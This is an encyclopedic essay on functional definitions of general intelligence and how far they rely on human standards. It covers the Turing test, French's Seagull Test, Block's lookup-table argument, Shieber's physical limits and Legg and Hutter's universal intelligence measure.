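# Functional definitions of general intelligence and how far they depend on humans

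## What it means to define intelligence by function

A functional definition of intelligence describes what a system does, such as achieving goals, solving problems or learning new tasks. It doesn't depend on what the system is made of, how it works inside or whether it feels anything. People define many things this way. For example, defining a clock as a device that shows the time covers sundials, pendulum clocks and quartz watches, which share almost no components. General intelligence is ability across many kinds of task, rather than skill at a few, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that has it. Many writers add that the machine must match or outdo humans.

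A functional definition can count an octopus or a computer program as intelligent on the same terms as a person, which is much of its appeal. But for most of the field's history, humans were the only clear example of general intelligence. A definition that never mentions human minds can still depend on humans, because people chose the tasks, wrote the test or supplied the scores used to interpret a machine's result.

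### What a system does, how it does it, and whether it resembles a human

Chess programs show that a system can match human results without using human methods or resembling a person. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, noted in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that chess programs played at grandmaster level with fewer intellectual mechanisms than a human player uses, and made up the difference with enormous amounts of computation. A functional definition considers only the results, but McCarthy also cared about the method. He compared competitive computer chess to geneticists organising fruit fly races and breeding flies to win them.

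In ordinary use, the word "intelligence" covers all three questions. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, lists five senses that researchers use: something that emerges from the brain, sophisticated and especially human-like behaviour, the capability to solve problems, the sum of various cognitive functions, and the capability to adapt to an environment. The brain sense concerns how a system works, and the behaviour sense tends to concern resemblance to humans. Problem solving and adaptation are functional. Xu settles on adaptation, but his definition is not purely functional. A system adapts when its measured performance tends to improve in a stable environment and its internal state also changes in certain directions, and only the performance can be observed from outside.

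Researchers who define intelligence by function often do so for practical reasons. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who proposed a ladder of AGI levels in 2023, graded systems by capabilities because little is known about the mechanisms inside many of them. They allowed that later definitions might include processes if more became known about those mechanisms, as Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out in *Unsocial Intelligence*. Defining intelligence by function excludes consciousness, sentience and abilities modelled on those of children from the criteria.

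### The imitation game and the Seagull Test

The best-known test of machine intelligence is both functional and a test of resemblance to humans. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator misidentifies the players as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

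In Turing's imitation game, the interrogator sees only typed answers, so the machine's construction, looks and voice don't count. But the machine has to pass for a person. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621; the correct sum is 105721. Turing considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, and replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. So a machine that can add instantly and without error has to hide that ability in order to win.

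Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play the imitation game well. That answer applies only to machines that pass the test. McCarthy called the test "one-sided" because a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about humans to imitate one.

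The psychologist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that the Turing test measures intelligence as human beings practise it. He compared it to a test for flight devised by two philosophers on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They can't define flight as moving through the air, because a tossed pebble does that, or as staying aloft, because clouds and balloons do, or by wings and feathers, because penguins have both. So they watch a real seagull on one radar screen and the candidate on another, and if they can never tell which is which, the candidate certainly flies. This Seagull Test rightly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jets, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps seagulls from other islands. French accepted that anything that passed the Turing test would be intelligent. He also objected that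 the test has no degrees, although most people would rank a dog's intelligence above a sparrow's and a sparrow's above a spider's.

French also argued that nobody could repair the test by banning unfair questions. Suppose the interrogator asks a sample of people beforehand how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or how good dry leaves are as hiding places. During the game she asks both witnesses the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's. The answers depend on associations that people acquire by living in human bodies and a shared culture. French wrote that even a person with eyes on the knees would have a detectably different web of associations, though the position of the eyes is not essential to intelligence. Banning such questions would not solve the problem, because any test of intelligence in general would have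 to probe categories and analogies, which also reveal these associations.

French's prediction that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass the Turing test has held up less well than his diagnosis. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body could answer questions of French's type with a simple algorithm. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a three-party version of the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and judges took the model for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations, according to the overview article *Artificial general intelligence* (2026). A five-minute chat is a much easier test than French's, but it is the length Turing named.

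The diagnosis still holds, and the 73 per cent figure tends to support it. Judges had to decide which of two witnesses was human, and they picked GPT-4.5 over the actual person nearly three times in four. This result reflects what judges expect people to sound like, and it hardly shows that GPT-4.5 was more intelligent than the people it beat. French (2000) called the test "too anthropocentric", meaning that it takes humans as the standard.

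In the introduction to his 1990 paper, French suggested that philosophers of AI may need a theory of intelligence and not simply a test for it. Seventeen years later, McCarthy still had no such theory to offer. He defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and wrote that it occurs in varying kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines. This definition is functional and names humans only as one case among others. Yet he answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition that does not depend on relating intelligence to human intelligence, because researchers could not yet characterise in general which computational procedures they want to call intelligent. One can object that he asked for too much. Procedures concern how goals are achieved, and somebody who could state exactly what achieving goals amounts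 to might not need to sort procedures at all.

### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can work in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They could be modelled on the brain but did not have to be, and they did not have to be conscious. People get tired, make mistakes and resist being forced into wars, and Gubrud thought that they had limited the pace of weapons development in the Cold War more than materials or technology had. His definition suited this concern, because a machine that removed the human limit would matter whatever went on inside it.

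The term spread by another route. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells the story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and adds that he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He liked the name's echo of the g factor, a concept from human psychology. Many psychologists infer this single factor from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

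Goertzel was less happy with the word "general", since every real system is better at some problems than at others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* and denies that general intelligence exists. She argues that abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. Goertzel's position makes a weaker claim than the one she denies, because the word is useful as long as some systems are more general than others.

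Companies and researchers now mean different things by AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind speaks of AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, set such statements beside research definitions, several of which are based on achieving goals in many environments, adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, or acquiring skills efficiently. Unlike the companies' definitions, these do not measure AI against humans. The division between companies and researchers is not clean, since Morris and her colleagues work for a company and graded machines against people in a research paper. Because definitions differ, a declaration such as OpenAI's in September 2026, which Fried (2026) reported in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI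 says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, can be true under one definition and false under another.

### Four ways for humans to enter a definition

Calling a definition anthropocentric can mean any of four things, and they differ in how much damage they do.

A definition of intelligence can require a trait known from people, such as consciousness, emotion, language, human senses or human ways of reasoning. This excludes systems built differently, just as requiring a seagull's plumage for flight would exclude aeroplanes. Functional definitions leave out such requirements by design, but the imitation game brings them back because imitating human mistakes can help a machine win.

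A functional definition of intelligence can be based on human tasks. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine could go into an average American home and make coffee. The machine may use any method, so the criteria include no human traits. But the kitchen, cupboards and cups suit human bodies and habits, so a very intelligent deep-sea creature would fail.

A definition can use human scores as units without requiring a system to work like a human, just as engineers rate engines in horsepower though engines don't work like horses. This works as long as everyone knows which human is meant, and Fletcher and Vu Khan observe that the company definitions don't specify whether it is the best one, an average one or one picked at random. Human scores also measure level of ability, which is separate from generality. As Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI”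 is imminent*, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general.

Finally, human interests can be the reason for choosing one set of tasks over another. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which an AI turns $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. The test doesn't compare the AI with a human competitor, but it makes sense only because people want money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hold that no definition of AGI avoids such judgements about what is worth having.

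Most definitions combine several of the four:

| Definition | Human traits as criteria | Human tasks as content | Human scores as units | Human interests as the reason for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Yes: the machine must pass for a person | Conversation on any field of human endeavour | How often interrogators err with two human players | Intellect matters, beauty and running speed do not |
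| Gubrud's AGI | Not consciousness, though the brain's complexity and speed count | Industrial and military work | Rivals or surpasses the human brain | Military power |
| OpenAI's charter | None | Most paid work | Outperforms humans | Economic value |
| McCarthy's ability to achieve goals | None | None named | None | Open: the procedures people "want to call intelligent" |

Defining intelligence by function instead of imitation removes the dependence on human traits but may leave the other three kinds of dependence on humans in place, as OpenAI's charter shows. McCarthy's definition removes nearly all four, but as it stands, it cannot be used to tell which of two machines is more intelligent. A definition that drops human tasks and scores has to replace them with something else.

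### The parts of a functional definition

French's islanders could have defined flight by function, for example as keeping oneself in the air and steering to a chosen place. That definition would have included helicopters. But they would still have had to make five decisions, which anyone who defines intelligence by function also faces. Each decision can make the definition depend on humans, most easily the choice of tasks, which may be human tasks, and the choice of scale, which may be based on human scores.

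A functional definition of intelligence has to specify what a tester may observe. The tester might look only at a system's inputs and outputs, or also at its internal workings. The definition also has to specify the tasks and how much each one counts, because the weights can change the ranking. In flight, for example, a hummingbird hovers better than a jet, but a jet can cross an ocean, so which one ranks higher depends on how much hovering counts.

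Functional definitions of intelligence would need to allow for help received beforehand. A pebble thrown by a philosopher moves through the air, but the philosopher's arm supplies the speed. In a test of intelligence, the corresponding help is prior knowledge, meaning whatever a system knows or has built in before it meets the task. Xu argues that a program that solves a problem because its developers told it how has executed their solution, and he does not count that as intelligence.

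A test of flight would need a scale, which could be metres and hours or multiples of what a seagull can manage. Its designers would also have to decide how to present the test. If a jet had to take off from a beach, it would fail even though it can fly. Similarly, a program that receives a picture puzzle as a string of numbers, or must reply in a format it has never met, may fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

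## Judging a system only by its inputs and outputs

Under the strictest rule, a tester may observe only what goes into a system and what comes out. Software engineers call this black-box testing. They supply inputs and compare the outputs and response times with what they expect, without looking at the code. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) applied this rule to intelligence in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* and expressed the result as a formula.

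In software testing, hiding the code stops testers from choosing inputs to suit a design they already know. Sritriratanarak and Garcia want to judge intelligence by responses alone for a similar reason, so that nobody can dismiss a system because it doesn't think as humans do. They expect no rigorous definition from philosophy, psychology or cognitive science, because those fields study intelligence as natural creatures show it. They compare relying on those fields to studying submarines with a zoologist's definition of swimming, an analogy borrowed from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. They approve of Turing's intention to judge from outside, but think he was wrong to assume that great skill at conversation implies intelligence.

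### What the definition leaves out and what it keeps

Sritriratanarak and Garcia set aside five concepts that people often bundle with intelligence: sensation, autonomy, agency, sentience and skill. They define a sensation as a trigger for action, so a robot that detects a low battery and drives to its charger has the functional equivalent of hunger. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside approval. Agency means having a goal and making decisions towards it, which even a simple control system does. A controller that can recommend a setting but not apply it has agency without autonomy. Sentience, which they don't distinguish from consciousness, means having an internal model of the world that includes oneself. Many philosophers would reject that definition. It is also hard to reconcile with the black-box rule, because a tester who sees only outputs can't check what an internal model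 contains.

Skill is harder to exclude from a definition of intelligence. A skilled system reliably picks one of the best outputs for each input. When the possible inputs are few enough to list, a look-up table does this perfectly without any intelligence. Sritriratanarak and Garcia therefore treat skill as separate from intelligence, much as François Chollet does in his definition based on how efficiently a system learns. Yet they also call skill part of intelligence, and they count large language models as partly intelligent because of their skill.

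They keep three components. Knowledge is information about the world, including kinds of objects, how they relate and what effects actions have. Reasoning covers predicting the results of an action and planning actions that lead to a desired state. The system has to plan in a reasonable time, because with unlimited time it could try every possible plan. Learning means improving knowledge and reasoning through experience without getting worse at unrelated things.

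Sritriratanarak and Garcia argue that a tester must test learning while a system still has storage to spare. Suppose a neural network sorts pictures into classes and has reached the point where doing better on one class must reduce accuracy on another. They hold that further training is then not learning, because the network has no storage left. But a tester can't tell from the outputs how full the storage is.

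Any system with at least one of the three components counts as partly intelligent, which makes intelligence a continuous quantity instead of a yes-or-no property. Sritriratanarak and Garcia support this by pointing out that intelligence varies among people. This isn't conclusive, because a quantity can vary smoothly and still have a threshold, as temperature does at the boiling point of water. The rule is also broad enough that, read literally, it gives a printed encyclopaedia a little intelligence because the book stores knowledge.

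### The formula, with one score worked out

The formula treats a system's picture of the world as four sets: kinds of object (M), actions (A), particular objects (O) and relationships (R). To compare two such pictures, it uses a measure of closeness:

closeness = 1 / (1 + √(m·ΔM² + a·ΔA² + o·ΔO² + r·ΔR²))

Each Δ is the difference between the two pictures in that set, and m, a, o and r fix how much each set matters. Identical pictures have a closeness of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they diverge. In simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is then:

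I = α·K + β·P / (γ·t) + δ·K′ + ε·P′ − ζ·t′

The Greek letters are weights. K is knowledge, P is the quality of planning and t is the time a system takes to choose its actions. The marked letters stand for how much each of these changes with new experience.

Suppose a robot tidies a storeroom, and every weight is 1. The robot doesn't know one kind of object, has two objects in the wrong place and has two relationships wrong. Counting mistakes gives √(1 + 0 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the closeness of its picture to the real storeroom is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Its plan would leave one object out of place, which gives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The other numbers are equally invented:

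| Term | What it measures | Value | Adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Closeness of the robot's picture to the real world | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| P and t | Closeness of the planned result to the goal, divided by the time taken to plan | 0.5 in 2 seconds | 0.25 |
| K′ | Improvement in the picture after a day's experience | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P′ | Improvement in planning after a day's experience | 0.05 | 0.05 |
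| t′ | Change in planning time after a day's experience | −0.2 seconds | 0.20 |
| I | Total | | 0.85 |

The last weighted term has a minus sign, so planning faster raises the score.

A second robot never learns. Its picture has a closeness of 0.5, and it takes half a second to plan as well as the first robot does. It scores 0.5 + 0.5/0.5 = 1.5, well above the first robot's 0.85. But if the three learning terms have a weight of 3 instead of 1, the first robot scores 1.55 and ranks higher. Sritriratanarak and Garcia give no values for the weights, so the formula can't rank the two robots. The scores also depend on the unit of time. Measuring time in minutes, with the weights left at 1, raises the first robot's score to about 15.4.

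### What a tester cannot read off the outputs

The formula subtracts one set from another and squares the result, but it has no rule for turning the difference between two sets into a number. The example counted mistakes, which is the obvious way to get one, but the count depends on how finely somebody describes the world. A robot that knows nothing about vehicles makes one mistake if the list has a single entry for vehicles and three if it has entries for cars, vans and trams.

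Even with a rule for subtraction, measuring K would require access to the system's internal model, because K compares that model with the real world. The planning term, P, is even more internal, because it concerns the state that the actions would produce within that model. Sritriratanarak and Garcia say that wrong predictions are a failure of knowledge, not of reasoning. So a robot that plans on the false belief that a door opens inwards can get full marks for planning while it pushes in vain against a door that opens outwards. An observer who sees only the robot stuck at the door can't tell whether it has a bad plan, a false belief or a different goal.

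Philosophers know this difficulty from debates about behaviourism, the view that mental states are only dispositions to behave. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block recounts an argument by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will not take the one on offer if they think it is a tube of axle grease. What a person does depends on beliefs and desires together, so neither can be defined by behaviour alone. A tester could still estimate a robot's beliefs by varying the situation, for instance by offering it many doors, but the estimate would be the tester's best theory of what is inside the robot.

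Sritriratanarak and Garcia concede much of this. They call measurement the biggest challenge and accept that any measurement is relative to the observer, whose own knowledge of the world is incomplete. A tester can probably judge a plan only against the plan the tester would have made. They imagine a chess-playing system that connects chess with a branch of mathematics nobody had linked to it. If the observer misses the connection, the measurement will be biased. They conclude that intelligence can probably be tested relative to the observer's own, but not absolutely.

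This concession makes the definition depend on humans, which it was designed to avoid. The criteria include no human traits, but human testers judge the system's answers against their own picture of the world. A system that knows something true that its testers don't could therefore lose marks for a correct answer.

### Why a definition might stay silent about mechanism

The case for leaving mechanism out of a definition doesn't depend on these faults, which belong to one formula. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the best version of that case in a footnote. Whether a machine needs human-like processes to achieve human-like results is an open empirical question, so a definition should not settle it. Suppose somebody defined intelligence as requiring neurons. If a machine without neurons later did everything that people do, it would still not be intelligent under that definition, and no experiment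 could count against that conclusion.

Whether building human-like processes into AI helps is an open question. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues contrast the views of researcher Richard Sutton, who holds that this tends to work much less well than general methods that exploit computing power, and neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who expects lessons from human cognition to make AI more effective. In a footnote, they give a reason of principle for staying neutral, whereas Morris and her colleagues did so for a practical reason when defining their levels of AGI.

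Block agrees with part of this. He imagines Martians who behave as humans do, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds process information very differently from ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. The footnote and the Martian example show that a definition shouldn't require human processes, but they don't show that it should accept every process.

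### Block's table machine

Block aimed his counterexample at a careful black-box definition that equates intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He specifies capacity because a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, can be intelligent without showing it.

Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, because English has finitely many words. Block imagines a large team of programmers who write down every one in which at least one party's replies are all sensible, and store the list in a simple machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine picks a random conversation from the list that begins with it and types the second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. It can converse sensibly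 for an hour on any subject, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

Block compares a machine that looks up its responses in a table to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced its table, with no one's intelligence to borrow, because all it does is search a list. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism.

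The argument extends beyond conversation. Block argues that an intelligent being could have senses that deliver a finite number of distinct signals in a given time, as a camera does. Programmers could in principle list every sequence of signals and store a response to each, which would give a robot every behavioural capacity a person has. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) concludes that such attacks apply to any test that considers only external behaviour, and so to most intelligence tests.

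Sritriratanarak and Garcia's formula gives the table machine two different scores, depending on whether we look inside it. If we do, we find no model of the world to compare with reality, so K is zero or undefined. If we judge the machine only by its answers, it knows as much as Aunt Bertha. The black-box rule requires the score based on answers, but their own remark that a perfect look-up table needs no intelligence implies the other one.

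### Limits of storage and time

One objection is that nobody could build the table, and Block's own estimate supports it. Assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences in an hour-long conversation, he calculates that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition he is attacking is a claim about what the concept of intelligence means.

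Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepted that logical point and asked how long a physical machine could converse using only a stored table of replies. A conversation that carries b bits of information has 2ᵇ possible versions, so each extra word multiplies the size of the table. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits, which Shieber rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about five bits a word, so a table of 10²⁰⁰ entries covers only about 670 bits of conversation, or a little under 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say.

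Shieber's second calculation adds the time it takes to fetch an answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a table the size of the universe would deliver its reply billions of years late. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he assumes one bit in every Planck volume, a cell about 10²⁰ times narrower than a proton. Even at that density, a memorising machine could pass a test of at most about 27 seconds. The limit falls below six seconds for a machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre.

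A single success could be luck, so Shieber repeats the test. If a system can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it handles more than three quarters of a random sample of 1,000 is about 1 in 10²⁷. He concludes that repeated minute-long conversations give overwhelming evidence that a system isn't relying on a lookup table, without the interrogator having to look inside it.

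Block might answer with a hybrid he suggests himself, a smaller table plus tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by turning people's statements into questions. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) rules this out because the table has to be exhaustive and can't rely on vaguely imagined tricks. The objection seems fair. Block's example persuades because a list is obviously unintelligent. If the hybrid depends mostly on unspecified tricks, it is no longer obvious that the machine lacks intelligence.

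*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes the argument that if a small program conversed well, we would have to suppose that it contains abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason to explain how it could be so compact. But the essay takes no position on whether two programs with identical behaviour could differ in whether they have a mind simply because one is exponentially larger.

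### Benchmarks, new tasks and learning

AI benchmarks are much easier to beat by memory than an hour of open conversation, because they are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, applies Block's point to benchmarks in general. He argues that passing one shows that a system produces correct answers but not how it produces them, so inferring general intelligence from success affirms the consequent. This is the fallacy of reasoning that because A would cause B, and B has happened, A must be the cause. In his example, you can't tell from an empty cookie jar who took the cookies.

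One benchmark Roitblat discusses, Winogrande, grew out of puzzles about pronouns. If councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, readers use common sense to work out that "they" means the councilmen. A program might choose the right answer only because "feared" appears more often near words like "councilmen". Roitblat makes a similar case against ARC-AGI, in which a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. He imagines people generating the possible patterns in advance and labelling each with its transformation, so that the machine only reports what they decided.

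The ARC scenario has Block's storage problem. A single grid of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours has 10⁹⁰⁰ possible colourings. Roitblat expects the puzzles' constraints to leave a manageable number of patterns, but he gives no estimate. A list of whole grids might be too large to store. If the labellers listed rules instead, the machine would have to recognise which rule fits an unfamiliar puzzle and apply it, which is a good part of what the puzzles are meant to test.

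Roitblat's logical point is correct but limited. An empty jar doesn't identify the thief, but further evidence can clear most of the suspects, and good tests rule out explanations in the same way. A system can't have memorized the answer to a task written after it was finished, or the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. Roitblat himself calls for experiments to find out whether a competence is general, and he compares them to studies that tested whether animals had learned specific associations or were using concepts. Researchers can use well-chosen behavioural tests like these to learn something about how a mind works.

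New tasks make the black-box rule harder to follow, however. A task is new only in relation to what a system has already met, so the tester needs to know about its training data or the contents of its memory, which the outputs don't show. New tasks also wouldn't help against Block's original machine, because Block stipulates that its table covers every typable remark.

Requiring a system to learn would not exclude Block's machine in a short test. Its table never changes, but each reply depends on the whole conversation so far. If the interrogator spends half an hour teaching it a new card game, it will appear to learn, because the stored replies will include better and better play, as Aunt Bertha's would have. A long enough test would defeat the machine, since every further lesson multiplies the size of the table. Block points out that people have limits too, and that few could pass a test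 lasting ninety years. *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) nevertheless maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. If so, the difference would have to appear after the hour is over, because Block stipulates that every reply within it is sensible.

### Whether mechanism comes back

Block anticipated that someone might repair the definition by requiring the system to give sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. He replied that anyone who adds this condition has accepted psychologism, because it concerns what happens inside the system. Shieber adopted a similar condition on storage and agreed that it describes the interior, but he showed that a tester can check it from outside, partly by relying on physics. The replies to Block based on storage and time therefore make the definition depend on internal mechanism,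 though the test can still treat the system as a black box.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) makes the internal condition central. It divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's full description (its program and stored data). A lookup table for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words needs 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and about 10⁴⁰³ bits. The logarithm of the number of entries is about 1,300, so the ratio is around 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A short multiplication program can handle longer and longer numbers without growing, so its ratio rises without limit. Choi says that such a system knows its subject, while the table has only memorised it.

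For any finite set of tests, Choi's definition can distinguish between systems that give the same outputs. A circuit that adds numbers of up to 64 digits gives the same answers within that range as a general program for addition. According to Choi, the circuit doesn't know addition, because longer numbers would need a larger circuit. A tester could reveal the difference with a 65-digit number, but only if they knew where the circuit's range ends.

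A limit on description length doesn't favour humans, and Block's Martians could meet it as easily as we do. Choi applies his ratio to both logic gates and brains. But a strict ban on exponential growth might exclude people, because Block notes that human thinking may only postpone this growth long enough for practical purposes.

Compactness may also fail to exclude everything that Block wants to exclude. He describes a robot with a computer that holds a complete theory of your psychology, works out what you would say and says it. Block doubts that this robot thinks, even though it needs no enormous table, but he admits that his argument here is incomplete. In a footnote about a variant controlled by a small person with a manual, he says that we are justified in calling it unintelligent because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. A limit on size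 was enough to exclude the table, but excluding this robot on the same ground as its variant would make resemblance to human minds a criterion again, and Block's Martians could fail it too.

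## Averaging performance over all possible environments

A definition of intelligence can avoid favouring human tasks by counting every possible task. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a formula they named universal intelligence.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, whatever their senses, goals or hardware. They also wanted an absolute scale, unlike IQ, which only compares a person with a group of people. A relative score for machines would keep shifting as technology improved, and some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude.

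### One sentence from some seventy definitions

The formula is a mathematical version of an informal definition that Legg and Hutter drew from some 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*). Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, described intelligence in terms of judgement and adapting to circumstances. W. V. Bingham described it as an organism's ability to solve new problems, and David Wechsler wrote of dealing effectively with the environment.

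Legg and Hutter found that most of these definitions describe an individual that interacts with something outside itself and succeeds or fails at some goal. The individual doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance, so it has to learn. They concluded: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

A statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence by listing abilities such as reasoning, planning and abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter instead treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, so an agent that succeeds through abilities no human has would count as intelligent.

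### Agent, environment and reward

The agent is whatever is being tested, and the environment is everything it interacts with. In each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The reward replaces instructions because a test for arbitrary machines can't assume they understand language. Animal trainers use food for the same reason. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it.

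Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2, and the observation is how the coins land. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after a while and switches to 0 or 2. Chess fits the same scheme, with more possible actions and rarer rewards.

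An agent's score in a single environment is its expected total reward, which depends on when the test stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds, the second leads by 936 to about 900.

Researchers usually keep an agent's total reward finite with a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less, but somebody has to choose the rate. At a common rate of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter avoid the choice by including only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late success, and the expected total reward, V, lies between 0 and 1.

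They also include only computable environments, those where a program could calculate the probability of each observation and reward. Games of chance qualify, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. Nobody could use a computer to test an agent in an environment that no program can describe, and no known law of physics requires such an environment.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

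There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They argue that using this principle is part of intelligence, and they give IQ tests as an example. A typical question asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, and the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Only 10 counts as correct because adding 2 is the simpler rule.

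They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and the environment's weight is 2⁻ᴷ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 11 bits has a weight of 1/2,048.

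Universal intelligence is the sum over all computable environments:

Υ(agent) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ · V

The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. Legg and Hutter want agents that bet on simple explanations to benefit on average, even though such bets sometimes fail. In one of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. Each yes wins the note until the 13th, when any sensible person says yes and the stranger shoots them. Someone who failed to notice the pattern might say no and survive. In an average over many environments, a trap like this should have little effect on the score.

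### How the formula ranks some agents

Legg and Hutter checked the formula against several agents:

| Agent | How it chooses actions | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action | Every pattern |
| Deep Blue | Searches for the best chess move | Everything except chess |
| Basic learner | Keeps the average reward for each action after each observation, and takes the best one 90 per cent of the time | A game that pays only for alternating between two actions |
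| Learner with a longer memory | Does the same with the last two rounds | A playground slide that pays well only after an unpaid climb |
| Short-term planner | Adds up the next two expected rewards | Plans with more steps |
| AIXI | Maximises expected reward over all computable environments | Nothing, on average |

The random agent scores lowest among agents that aren't trying to fail. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below the basic learner because it excels only at chess, which has a small weight, and fails in very simple environments. Agents with more memory and planning score higher than the basic learner.

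AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, starts with every computable environment, weighted by 2⁻ᴷ. After each round it lowers the weights of environments that fit its experience badly, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the new weights. Universal intelligence averages over the same environments with the same initial weights, so AIXI gets the top score by construction. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every input.

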